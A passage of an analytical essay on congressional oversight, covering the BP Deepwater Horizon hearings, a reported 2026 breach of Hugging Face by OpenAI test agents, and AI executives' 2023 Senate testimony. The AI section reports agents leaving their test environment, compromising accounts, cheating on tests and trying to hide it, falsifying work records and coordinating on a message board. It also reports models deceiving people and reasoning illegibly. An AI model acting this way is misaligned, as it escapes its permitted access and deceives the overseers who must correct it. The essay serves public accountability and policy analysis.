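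The emails about centralizers were the most damaging. After Halliburton's representative recommended 21, a BP engineering manager found 15 more in Houston and arranged to fly them to the rig. John Guide, who led BP's well team, objected that installing them would take 10 hours. Another BP engineer, Brett Cocales, wrote to a colleague, "who cares, it's done, end of story, will probably be fine". He then gave an engineering reason, sound or not, that he would rather have to repair the cement than get the pipe stuck. The letter printed that reason, but Waxman left it out when he read the earlier words aloud at the hearing.

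BP's planning documents also gave conflicting recommendations. Two nearly identical versions of an April review recommended the liner, while a third, undated version called the single string the best choice for both cost and the well's long-term integrity. The documents prove that BP's engineers knew the risks and calculated the savings, but not that the savings determined every decision.

Much of the expert criticism in the letter came from Halliburton and some from Transocean, and both companies faced potential liability themselves. The committee also consulted two independent engineers, one of whom called the missing cement test "horribly negligent". Waxman and Stupak wrote that their understanding would probably change as the investigation went on, but their public language was less careful. Stupak told BP's chief executive that the company "blew it", and the Los Angeles Times' *Gulf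 oil spill* (2010) reported that Waxman in July attacked a "series of reckless decisions".

### Identical spill plans

On June 15 the heads of ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips, Shell's American business and BP America testified together before the subcommittee on energy and environment, chaired by Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat. None testified under subpoena. The committee had asked the companies only the week before for their plans for dealing with a spill in the Gulf.

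The same contractor had written all five oil companies' spill response plans. Waxman (2010), in *Opening Statement of Rep. Henry A. Waxman*, compared BP's passage on an uncontrolled undersea leak with ExxonMobil's and found the same promise, word for word, to "assemble a team of technical experts". Four of the plans discussed protecting walruses, which do not live in the Gulf. Three gave a phone number for an expert who had died in 2005. In its plan, BP claimed that it could handle a spill of 250,000 barrels a day, several times what was then escaping from the well.

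The executives admitted that the walruses were embarrassing. Rex Tillerson of ExxonMobil made a more important admission when Stupak asked how his company could cope with a spill four times larger than BP's. He answered that when such spills happen "we are not well equipped to deal with them", according to the transcript in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Drilling Down on America's Energy Future* (2013). He also gave a reasonable defence of the copied text, saying that the companies' plans ought to look alike because they share boats, booms and contractors, and that regulations prescribe much of the content. That defence shifts some of the blame to the agency that had accepted the plans. Two weeks later, the chairs wrote to the other four companies for more information, according to *Waxman, Markey, Stupak Question Oil Companies on Spill Response Plans* (2010), from Senator Markey's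 office.

BP's rivals were much more willing to discuss BP's well. Tillerson said that ExxonMobil would have used a liner, a different cement and a locking seal, and would have tested the cement before removing the heavy mud that held the gas down. John Watson of Chevron said he would not have run a full string of casing either. Both men were partly reacting to the committee's letter, published the day before. The government had just halted deepwater drilling, and both wanted to persuade Congress that the disaster was BP's alone. Joe Barton of Texas, the full committee's ranking member, compared the exercise to a radio phone-in after a football defeat.

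At the hearing, Lamar McKay, who ran BP America, would not apologise for the company's low estimates of the leak or say whether BP would put money into an escrow account for victims. BP agreed to a $20 billion claims fund at the White House the next day. The hearing may have added to the pressure on BP, but the President's negotiation is the more likely cause of the agreement.

### What Hayward would not answer

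Tony Hayward, BP's chief executive, testified under oath on June 17. The committee had given him an extra week to prepare. In the invitation, Waxman (2010) had asked him to bring someone who could answer technical questions under oath. Hayward brought a drilling engineer, but Stupak ruled that Hayward could only consult the engineer and had to give every answer himself.

Hayward gave few answers. He said repeatedly that he had played no part in the decisions and would not draw conclusions until the investigations had finished. John Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, went through the five decisions and asked whether Hayward could assure the committee that BP had not made them to save time and money. Hayward could not, and he could not recall most of the sums and hours involved, so Dingell asked for them in writing. After a recess, Stupak complained of Hayward's "lack of candor". Scientific American's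 *Congress Hammers BP CEO for Dodging Deepwater Spill Responsibility* concluded that hours of questioning had turned up very little new information.

Hayward conceded that the issues in the letter were "legitimate areas for concern", and said he believed the crew had not fully circulated the mud. He said BP's own investigators were looking at seven areas, including the cement, the pressure test and three failures of the blowout preventer, the stack of valves on the seabed that should have shut the well. He also said BP had already tightened its testing of blowout preventers.

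The most useful evidence about BP's management came from its executives' emails. Committee staff searched those of Hayward, the chief executive, and the two executives responsible for exploration, and found nothing to suggest that any of them had heard about the dangers at Macondo. Hayward, who had promised in 2007 to focus "like a laser" on safety, confirmed that he had known only that the well had found oil. He pointed out that BP drills hundreds of wells a year, which is fair, but his safety policy had not led anyone to send a well in this much trouble to senior management for review. BP also gave the committee employees' notes of a 2007 meeting in Houston, at which Hayward had argued that layers of checking can increase risk and that individuals should be accountable instead.

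Hayward's caution was predictable because the Attorney General had opened a criminal investigation, and any guess he made under oath could have hurt him or the company. The committee already had the names of the engineers who made the decisions, and private interviews with them would probably have been more useful than a day of questioning him.

### The National Commission

President Obama created the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling by executive order on May 21, 2010. Its seven members were to find the causes of the spill and recommend ways to prevent another, with a final report due in January 2011. The co-chairs were Bob Graham, a former Democratic senator from Florida, and William Reilly, who had run the Environmental Protection Agency under a Republican president. Fred Bartlit, a trial lawyer, ran the investigation into causes as chief counsel.

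Only Congress can give a presidential commission subpoena power, as it did for the Warren Commission on President Kennedy's assassination, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Lawmakers propose giving spill commission subpoena authority*. On June 23 the House passed a bill to give the spill commission that power. The vote was 420 to 1, according to a letter to the Senate's leaders published by Senator Markey's office. In July Senator Jim DeMint, a South Carolina Republican, blocked the bill in the Senate, saying he was acting for another member of his caucus, according to *GOP Still Thwarting Spill Panel*, from the Society of Environmental Journalists (SEJ). SEJ's *Deep-Sixing the Facts* (2010) reports that Congress also removed $12 million for the commission from a spending bill that summer. A fourth attempt to pass the subpoena bill failed before the autumn elections, a day after the commission's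 co-chairs had said that the lack of subpoena power was hurting their work, according to *Push to empower Obama's spill panel fails again*, from Senator Shaheen's office.

The commission therefore had to ask the companies for evidence. BP, Halliburton and Transocean supplied documents and let staff interview some employees, though other witnesses did not take part. The companies had reasons to cooperate, since the commission was going to recommend how the government should regulate them, and other investigators could compel much of the same evidence. The commission could also use sworn testimony from a joint inquiry by the Coast Guard and the drilling regulator. It also arranged tests of the cement. Halliburton provided ingredients like those it had used at Macondo, and Chevron's laboratory tried to make a stable mixture from them.

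### Two accounts of the causes

Chevron's laboratory could not make a stable version of the cement. In October 2010 the commission's staff announced that the cement used in the well had probably been unstable, and that Halliburton had seen warning signs in its own tests that February. These findings suggested that Halliburton's cement was part of the cause. In June the House committee had relied on Halliburton's staff to explain why BP's cement job was likely to fail, and had blamed BP for ignoring the contractor's advice.

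The commission also concluded that the oil and gas had come up inside the casing, through failed cement at the bottom. The June letter had focused on the space outside the casing, which is why it counted the barriers there and raised concerns about the wellhead seal. The commission thought the single string had made a good cement job harder, but could not say whether it had led directly to the blowout. It was also unsure whether 15 more centralizers would have prevented the disaster, though it thought the way BP had decided against them was revealing.

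It put more weight on the final hours. Before removing the heavy mud, the crew ran a pressure test to see whether the well was sealed. The readings indicated that it was not, but BP's and Transocean's men convinced themselves that it was, and then missed signs that gas was entering the well. Stupak had mentioned the pressure test at Hayward's hearing, but it was not among the five decisions in the letter.

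The two inquiries also differed over motive. Waxman and Stupak had written that BP appeared to have repeatedly taken risks to save time or money. In November Bartlit said that he had not yet seen a case where anyone consciously chose money over safety, which annoyed several Democrats. The final report, in January 2011, said that many of the companies' risky decisions had saved time and money, whether or not anyone had meant to trade safety for them. This fits the emails better than either earlier statement, because they show that Guide was counting hours and Cocales thought the well would be fine.

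The commission's broadest conclusion was that the mistakes of BP, Halliburton and Transocean put the safety culture of the whole industry in doubt. Halliburton and Transocean, the contractors, worked for oil companies all over the world, so their failures were unlikely to be confined to BP. The commission also blamed the regulator for lacking the expertise and independence to check what the companies proposed. The House hearing on spill plans had already shown that the five companies shared a weakness, but only in their preparations for cleaning up. Executives of BP's rivals had still been able to say that they would have done better at preventing a blowout, and the committee had little evidence to contradict them.

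### Too many hearings?

McKay testified before at least three committees in the two months after the blowout, including twice before Energy and Commerce. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Hearing Summary* lists him with Transocean's chief executive, Steven Newman, and both men also appeared at the House Natural Resources Committee's *Outer Continental Shelf Oil and Gas Strategy* (2010) hearings in late May. Burgess said he had not got "a bit of information" from the companies at the first oversight hearing and had learned far more from two widows in Louisiana, whose husbands had told them about their worries on the rig.

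Some of the questioning had little to do with the accident. Fred Upton, a Michigan Republican, complained that the committee had sent the oil companies written questions about climate policy. Barton used Hayward's hearing to apologise to him for the claims fund, calling it a "shakedown", and the remark got more attention than anything Hayward said. Burgess objected several times that no federal regulator had testified. The committee held a hearing with regulators on July 20, three months after the blowout.

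All this supports the charge that committees were competing for publicity. A counterargument is that the documents they released gave later investigators somewhere to start. The June letter made BP's emails, Halliburton's modelling and the cost figures public less than two months after the blowout and seven months before the commission reported. The commission later examined all five decisions discussed in the letter. On June 8, Waxman and Stupak also asked the Chemical Safety Board to conduct its own investigation, and the board replied ten days later (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, 2010).

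Even so, the commission would probably have found most of this material without the committee, because BP was investigating itself and the Coast Guard inquiry was already taking sworn evidence. The early release also did harm by fixing attention on BP's cost-cutting months before anyone had tested Halliburton's cement. The document work is still much easier to justify than the hearings, most of which added nothing to the later inquiries.

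### The prosecution of David Rainey

One dispute from the hearings, over the size of the leak, ended in a criminal trial. The official estimate in the first weeks was 1,000 barrels a day, then 5,000. Markey confronted McKay with a confidential BP document from the first week that gave a range of 1,000 to 14,000. McKay answered that the public figures came from the joint command led by the Coast Guard, and that BP had given the command its range. By mid-June government scientists thought the rate might be as high as 60,000.

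In November 2012 federal prosecutors charged David Rainey, BP's former vice president for exploration in the Gulf, with obstructing Congress and lying to federal agents. They alleged that he had obstructed Congress by withholding higher estimates of the oil flow when Markey's subcommittee asked about it in May 2010. Rainey pleaded not guilty. BP pleaded guilty to obstructing Congress, 11 counts of manslaughter and two environmental offences, and agreed to pay $4 billion.

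A federal judge threw out the obstruction charge in 2013, partly because the statute mentions committees but not subcommittees. An appeals court restored it the next year. When the trial opened in June 2015, the judge dismissed the charge again, believing Rainey could not get a fair trial without testimony from members of Congress and their staff. Rainey's lawyers had wanted to question them about the inquiry, but the House had resisted, relying on the constitutional clause that protects legislators from being questioned about their work. The jury then acquitted Rainey of lying to the agents.

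No jury ever decided whether Rainey had misled Congress. BP's guilty plea is weak evidence that he did, since the company was settling a much larger case and had strong reasons to finish it. For other executives, the case shows that a false or incomplete answer to a subcommittee can lead to a felony conviction for the company and several years under indictment for the individual, but convicting the individual may depend on whether legislators are willing to testify.

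## Congressional inquiries into the 2026 Hugging Face breach

### The breach and OpenAI's disclosures

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and compromised Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, later told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents and that about 700 took part in the attack (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

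The breach is the closest AI counterpart so far to an industrial accident that Congress could investigate. OpenAI, like Boeing and BP, held most of the records of a complicated technical failure, and its staff may have missed warnings. The harm, however, was far smaller than in the MAX crashes or the Macondo blowout.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 and suspected that an autonomous AI agent was responsible. On July 21, OpenAI acknowledged that the agent was its own and that the company had lowered its models' guardrails for a test, as the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) recounts in a letter to OpenAI. A week later, OpenAI added that its models had compromised accounts on other companies' services. It gave a talk on the incident at a security conference on August 6 and published a long report on August 26. Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, carried out an outside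 assessment, which METR published the same day.

OpenAI gave a detailed account of its own failure before any committee compelled it to. Boeing's coordination sheets, by contrast, became public only because a House committee released them. Members of Congress could be most useful by finding out what OpenAI had left out.

### Five letters in six weeks

Members of Congress asked most of their questions in letters to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Each letter's influence depended on what its sender could do next.

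| Date and sender | Power behind the letter | Request and deadline | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 31: Andy Ogles (Republican) and Delia Ramirez (Democrat) | Chair and ranking member of the House cybersecurity subcommittee | A briefing, no deadline | Not public |
| August 10: Greg Casar and 28 other House Democrats | None, as minority members | 23 answers and the logs by August 24 | A reply on August 31, without the logs |
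| September 2: Casar | None | Full answers by September 15 | No formal answer known |
| September 9: Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | None as an individual minority senator | Seven answers by September 24 | No formal answer known |
| September 9: Josh Hawley (Republican) | Chair of a Senate subcommittee, able to call hearings | 16 answers and documents by October 1 | A press statement, and no formal answer known |

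The first letter was bipartisan and contained the smallest request. In the letter, published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), Ogles and Ramirez worried that OpenAI's models had overcome their controls and that OpenAI had apparently failed to notice in time. They also warned that safety guardrails can prevent defenders from using AI models to investigate an attack. It is unclear whether OpenAI gave the requested briefing. Ramirez signed Casar's much longer letter ten days later, which suggests that she still had questions.

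Casar, a Texas Democrat, chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, a group of left-leaning members that has no investigative powers. On August 10, he and his colleagues also wrote to Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, to ask for public hearings at which the heads of the largest AI companies would testify under oath. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* that the decision lay with Johnson and the Republican committee chairs. Johnson had met Altman in June and called the meeting very good and productive.

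### Casar's 23 questions

Casar asked when the agents first tried to get past OpenAI's security, when OpenAI learned of it, and when the company could have stopped them. He also asked whether anyone inside or outside OpenAI had warned that such an incident might happen.

Casar also asked how many times in the past year a model in use inside OpenAI had acted outside its authorised boundary, and how many of those events the company had disclosed to a government body, an affected company or the public. Many unreported breaches would suggest a weakness in how the company handles hazards, whereas a single breach could be bad luck.

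Casar had no regulator's rules to apply, so he based his questions on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for rating dangerous capabilities and choosing safeguards to match. He asked what rating the models had received, who had decided it, and whether the required safeguards were in place before the test began.

According to the Office of Rep. Casar, OpenAI admitted in February 2026 that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy, meaning a model's ability to work for long periods without direction. That month it released a model that it rated high risk for cybersecurity, but left out certain safeguards that the framework prescribed because it said the model lacked this autonomy. If this is right, OpenAI relied on the absence of an ability that it had no good way to measure. Boeing had likewise relied on an assumption about pilots' reactions that its own simulator result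 called into question.

Casar ended by asking what OpenAI still did not know. This is a good question to ask any company after an accident, because investigators can use an honest answer to decide where to look next and can check a confident denial later.

### OpenAI's reply of August 31

OpenAI answered a week late and mostly referred Casar to already public material: its conference talk, its August report, the METR and Redwood assessment, and technical reports from Hugging Face and the software company JFrog. Casar (2026) replied on September 2, calling the answer insufficient and listing nine points it had not settled.

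He had asked for counts of unauthorised internet access and of actions outside authorised boundaries, and these were two of the nine. In a footnote, OpenAI had mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" without describing or counting them. The company had not confirmed or denied press reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests. It had also not said how it rated the models under the Preparedness Framework, or whether it had told law enforcement or any government agency about the breach.

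OpenAI also had not released the exact instructions and scoring incentives it gave the agents, although the outside investigators had described them. It had not said what happened to the credentials and data the models took, or whether it had found every unauthorised action. It had not promised guardrails that would guarantee no repeat, or said whether it would keep pursuing self-improving AI before such guardrails existed.

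The demand for a guarantee was unreasonable, since no company can honestly promise that a complicated system will never fail again. Most of the other demands were fair. OpenAI could have answered the question about law enforcement with a yes or no, and the question about the models' rating by giving a level and a date.

OpenAI had a stronger case for withholding the logs, because a full record of a successful attack might contain other companies' data or details useful to a future attacker. A committee could have received the logs privately and published only what was safe. Casar was acting without a committee and asking for public release, which made it easier for OpenAI to refuse.

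It is hard to say whether Casar's letter affected what OpenAI published without a record of when the company decided to write its August 26 report. The report appeared two days after his deadline, but OpenAI had been making disclosures since July and had already spoken at the security conference. The August 31 reply is a clearer result of his questions. Casar said it revealed significant security errors by OpenAI and in outside software that the company used.

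### The September letters

By September 9, senators had information beyond OpenAI's report. Sen. Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote in a letter that researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's (Office of Sen. Blumenthal, 2026). The researchers suggested that OpenAI had learned of this by June and cut off the agents' access. Blumenthal asked when the company had found out and why it had not disclosed the episode. If the researchers were right, OpenAI knew its account was incomplete.

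Blumenthal also asked why OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, a more powerful model, on September 3, only weeks after the breach. OpenAI had itself described the model as "less monitorable". The question was fair, but it used the company's candour against it. No law required OpenAI to publish that assessment, and a company that expects a hostile letter each time may publish less. Blumenthal's proposed solution, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would make outside audits mandatory.

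Blumenthal's last question dealt most directly with how OpenAI is run. The company's board had a Safety and Security Committee, which was supposed to advise it on critical safety decisions. He asked when the committee had learned of the breaches, what role it had played in the investigation, and whether the company had rejected any of its recommendations. Muilenburg had also pointed to a board safety committee when he testified for Boeing. A list of rejected recommendations would help outsiders judge whether such a committee has any influence.

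Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wrote to Altman the same day. His was the only September letter written with a chair's authority, and he called it the start of an investigation. Axios' *Scoop* reports that he was responding to findings in OpenAI's own report, although he complained that the company had redacted many important details. He called it "reckless" to keep testing after staff had detected problematic behaviour, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. Casar had already dated two missed warnings to June 27 and July 5, when OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity and the evaluations continued.

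Those dates make the charge plausible but do not prove it. Security systems produce false alarms, and whether the conduct was "reckless" depends on what the people who saw the alerts understood and who decided to carry on. The House committee investigating Boeing had internal emails and interviews to help it answer such questions. Hawley asked for the right kind of evidence, internal communications, but he would have needed OpenAI to hand them over.

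Hawley's letter also drew on that week's public warnings from Anthropic researchers that AI could kill everyone. In *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, Kapko (2026) quotes him asking Altman, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" That question belongs in a debate about new law and does little to establish why OpenAI let the tests continue.

On September 10, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, separately called on Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to the information needed to assess OpenAI's models. This would have left the technical questions to people able to judge the answers.

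OpenAI responded to the senators through the press. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans calling the breach an important moment for AI safety. Evans said that OpenAI had investigated extensively, published a detailed report, and explained how it was strengthening its security. Casar had received much the same answer, which did not address the senators' complaint that the report was incomplete. No formal answer to Blumenthal or Hawley, or to Casar's second letter, appears to be public, though OpenAI may have replied privately.

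Hawley could have sought a subpoena. As a subcommittee chair, he would probably have needed help from the chair of the full homeland security committee, a vote, or the consent of his ranking member, the New Jersey Democrat Andy Kim. Kim was also worried about AI incidents, so he might have readily agreed.

### The Senate hearing of September 30

Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing on September 30, the day before his deadline for OpenAI's documents. The timing was poor because the senators had OpenAI's published account, the outside assessment and press reports, but could not count on having any internal documents. The House committees had collected company records before they questioned the heads of Boeing and BP.

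Hawley said Altman had declined a request to testify. Without him, nobody from OpenAI had to explain the decision to continue testing or make a promise in public. The senators would probably have learned little new from him, since they had few documents to challenge him with. The engineers who saw the alerts in June and July would have been more useful witnesses.

Painter gave the most detailed evidence about the breach. Painter (2026) stressed in written testimony, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done. Liu reports that Painter described about 1,200 agents joining a shared message board and exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents had found ways to cheat on their tests and spent days trying to hide it. Painter called the attack on Hugging Face "just an offshoot" of that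 more ambitious goal.

OpenAI might only need better security around the test if the attack had been an isolated event. If it grew out of a wider effort to cheat and avoid detection, the company also needs to find out how its training produced agents that behave this way. METR's main figures had been public since August, and Casar had already used several of them in his September letter, but the hearing brought them to a larger audience.

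Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, testified about the industry as a whole. He said researchers were already seeing models knowingly deceive people while pursuing other goals, and their abilities were improving faster than the tools for monitoring them. He recommended independent tests throughout a model's development, closer monitoring, and keeping models' reasoning readable to humans. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how soon AI systems would communicate in ways people could not clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn answered. He said researchers had seen such reasoning in an OpenAI model the year before and had no reliable solution.

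Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos also testified. Gaudette described an AI-assisted attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, which failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. He urged Congress to make it easier for companies to share information about attacks and to give operators a clearer federal contact during an attack.

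#### Liability

Hawley argued at the hearing that AI companies should pay for the damage their agents cause, saying "if you break it, you pay for it." Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the subcommittee that some existing laws might already apply, including state rules on negligence and defective products. Criminal law fits less well because it usually requires proof of a person's intent, and nobody told the agents to attack anyone. Ohm urged lawmakers to consider strict liability for cases where agents cause injury or death or damage critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a company pays whether or not it was careless.

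Hawley planned a bill on the subject, which put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). A change in the law was therefore far from certain. OpenAI had more reason to worry about the courts. The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had sued OpenAI in California over the breach, alleging that the company broke the state's computer-access law. The group wanted the court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other companies' systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but accepted that the breach was serious. If the case proceeds, the plaintiffs may be able to demand internal records that OpenAI has not given Congress.

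#### China

The disagreement over China did not follow party lines. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, worried that slowing AI development could put the United States at a disadvantage if China did not slow down too. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, wanted stronger safeguards but no pause, because China would not pause either. Gallego doubted that China would hold back less than the United States, asking why a government that severely restricts the internet and social media would let rogue agents "go crazy" in its own economy.

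Gallego's point is a good reply to the idea that China would tolerate agents it could not control, but it doesn't show that China would slow down. The argument over a pause also has little bearing on smaller obligations. Requiring a company to report breaches or keep its logs would slow it only slightly in a race. Kim had warned at the hearing that policymakers do not know how many incidents there are because companies may never report them publicly.

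### Investigators who needed OpenAI's permission

OpenAI chose METR and Redwood and set the terms of their investigation, and they had none of the authority of an accident board. Casar wrote that they had six days of supervised access, did not see everything the models had produced, and could examine only the period from June 26 to July 13, but Blumenthal, citing the *New York Times*, put the period at one week. Blumenthal also asked OpenAI whether it had refused the investigators anything.

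Even on Casar's longer estimate, the limits left questions open. The agents had first crossed OpenAI's internet boundary on May 26, a month before the period began. The investigators also could not follow a reported compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure after July 13. They relied on AI to help analyse the material and said they could not rule out errors. Among the questions METR listed as unanswered was whether the incident was "part of a broader pattern", which several of the letter writers most wanted to know.

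OpenAI deserves some credit for letting outsiders assess the incident, since nobody could have forced it to do so that quickly. METR and Redwood found that agents had tried to falsify records of their work and that none had alerted a human. Members of Congress relied heavily on these findings, which made the incident look much worse than OpenAI's first statements had.

The Deepwater Horizon commission had also relied on voluntary cooperation, but it could check what the companies supplied against cement tests it arranged and sworn testimony from the Coast Guard's inquiry. METR and Redwood had no comparable inquiry to draw on, and because the model was unreleased, they could not rerun the incident without OpenAI's help.

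According to The Decoder, METR has said that a fuller investigation would establish which models took part, what safeguards were active, and whether the agents deceived people or would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators would then look for the cause, including whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, and judge whether the company's planned remedies would work. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months and suggests a narrower first investigation to give the public the basic facts sooner.

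*How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026), a Brennan Center for Justice brief, argues that the government should examine systemic failures with regulation in mind. Congressional staff are unlikely to work out why a training run produced a deceptive agent, but a committee can demand that a company give qualified investigators the records they need. It can also ask about budgets, deadlines and ignored alerts. In the Hugging Face case, the technical investigators had limited access and the legislators had even less.

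### Australia's two inquiries

Australian senators had trouble getting the same companies to attend a hearing. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. A Senate inquiry led by the Greens, a small left-wing party, was already studying how AI and data centres affect communities, industries, water and energy. It invited Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to a hearing in Canberra on October 1.

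Altman and Amodei both declined to appear, according to *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia’s Senate inquiry on AI* (Stan, 2026). Their companies said the invitations had arrived only late the week before. Anthropic asked for another date and said it would send executives from the United States and Australia, but did not name them. OpenAI said it could not arrange for its executives to appear in time.

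The short notice is a reasonable excuse for missing that date, but OpenAI arranged for its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to fly to Sydney for an October 6 hearing before a different body, the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. That committee had not asked for Altman or Amodei, and OpenAI had already sent it a written submission. OpenAI said it would stay in touch with the Senate inquiry about later hearings. Sarah Hanson-Young, who chaired the inquiry, objected that the matter could not "all be done behind closed doors".

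Parliament had created the joint committee on August 20 to examine AI's opportunities and risks, from jobs and copyright to national security, and told it to report by November 30. With such a broad remit and about three months to report, it was not well placed to investigate one intrusion in depth. Companies facing several inquiries at once can often choose the one that suits them. By sending Kwon to this one, OpenAI could say that a senior executive was cooperating with Parliament while avoiding the senators who had asked for its chief executive because of the Medicare incident.

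### Plans for 2027

When Democrats take over Congress on January 3, 2027, Hawley will lose his subcommittee chair and its authority. A Democrat could continue his investigation, and Kim has already shown interest. Casar's list of unanswered questions would be a good starting point, and this time Democrats could subpoena the answers.

By late November, however, leading Democrats were talking mostly about a different company, the AI chipmaker Nvidia. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) is a running record of what lawmakers say they will investigate. The statements it lists for November 23 all concern Nvidia, whose board had just reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive after pressure from President Trump. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia and the Commerce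 Department. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, said the company still owed Congress answers about whether it had complied with export controls. Kim wanted Huang and two cabinet members to testify under oath.

Some Republicans were asking similar questions. Three House committees, still under Republican control, had scheduled a transcribed interview with Huang for December 1 and were due to hear from Nvidia's general counsel the next day.

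## What AI executives have told Congress since 2023

Congress had been questioning AI executives for three years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, mostly to ask for their advice. The heads of Boeing and BP had to explain decisions made before fatal accidents, whereas AI executives discussed possible harms and legislation. Senators therefore spent much more time on what the government should do than on the companies' past conduct.

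### Questions before an accident

On May 16, 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, Sam Altman of OpenAI testified under oath before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Richard Blumenthal chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley was its ranking member. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three rules they would make if they were "queen or king for a day", a question nobody asked Boeing's chief executive. Blumenthal and Hawley both wrote Altman much angrier letters after the 2026 breach.

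The senators had few documents to work from. The published transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), lists what Blumenthal added to the record: letters and memos from professional bodies, advocacy groups, a rival AI company and a union member at Google's parent, plus one advocacy group's report of more than 1,200 pages. The list includes no internal files from OpenAI or IBM, the other company that testified. Hawley based his questions about elections on an academic paper.

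The senators could, however, try the product themselves. Amy Klobuchar's staff had asked ChatGPT to write a tweet about long lines at a polling place in Minnesota, and it sent voters to a made-up address. Blumenthal opened the hearing with a clone of his own voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. The House investigators of Boeing had no easy way to test an airliner. But a chatbot's bad answer is not evidence of what its developer knew before releasing the chatbot.

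### Altman's proposal for a licensing agency

Altman raised licensing in his opening statement and later gave Senator Kennedy the details. He proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away. Models would have to pass specific safety tests before release, such as tests of whether they could copy themselves and escape onto the internet. Independent experts would also audit the models.

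Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked which models would need a licence. Altman said a threshold based on the computing power used to build a model would be easiest, but he preferred one based on what the model could do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He wanted lighter rules for start-ups, researchers and open-source projects. He also told Mazie Hirono of Hawaii that he had much more powerful future systems in mind, not the models of 2023.

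Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest. When Lindsey Graham of South Carolina asked whether the country needed a new agency, she said she didn't think so, and Graham replied that he could not understand that. Later, Cory Booker of New Jersey asked more gently whether she could imagine needing a specialised agency, and she said "absolutely". It is hard to tell whether she was conceding the point for IBM or just being agreeable.

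Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, went further than Altman. He proposed a cabinet-level agency, safety reviews like those for new drugs, and the power to recall products. He also warned of regulatory capture, in which rules burden small companies and change little at the big ones.

Some senators doubted that an agency would work. Blumenthal said the companies would "run circles around" an agency that lacked its own money and scientists. Hawley thought the industry would end up controlling it and suggested letting people sue AI companies instead. He was still arguing for liability at his hearing on the Hugging Face breach three years later.

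The senators were friendly. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies ever pleading with senators to regulate them. Booker praised Altman's values. Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the new rules, and Altman replied that he loved his current job.

This friendliness led to weak questioning. Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but suggested that Altman might have meant its effect on jobs. Altman responded by talking about jobs. Marcus, a fellow witness, had to point out that Altman had not named his worst fear. Altman then said that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world" in many ways. Blumenthal thanked him and did not ask for an example.

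Hawley asked whether companies should pause development for six months, as an open letter had urged. Altman said that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5. He said the company saw no sign that training its next model would itself be dangerous, but that this might change. The 2026 breach came from models that OpenAI was testing. The witnesses in 2023 had recommended testing models before release as a safeguard, but the hearing barely touched on the danger that a model might do harm during testing.

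### Amodei's warning about biological weapons

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified before the same subcommittee on July 25, 2023, alongside the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Amodei was more specific about danger than Altman had been. He said that Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to study whether AI could help people make biological weapons. He said that existing models could supply some of the missing steps, though unreliably, and that if progress continued, there was a substantial risk that models would be able to supply all of them within two or three years.

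He asked Congress to secure the supply chain for AI chips and models, require safety tests before powerful new models are released, and fund research on how to measure what models can do. He and Altman largely agreed on testing before release. His forecast included a date, so legislators could later check it against events. The study behind it was harder to check because senators received a summary without the underlying results.

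### The closed Insight Forums

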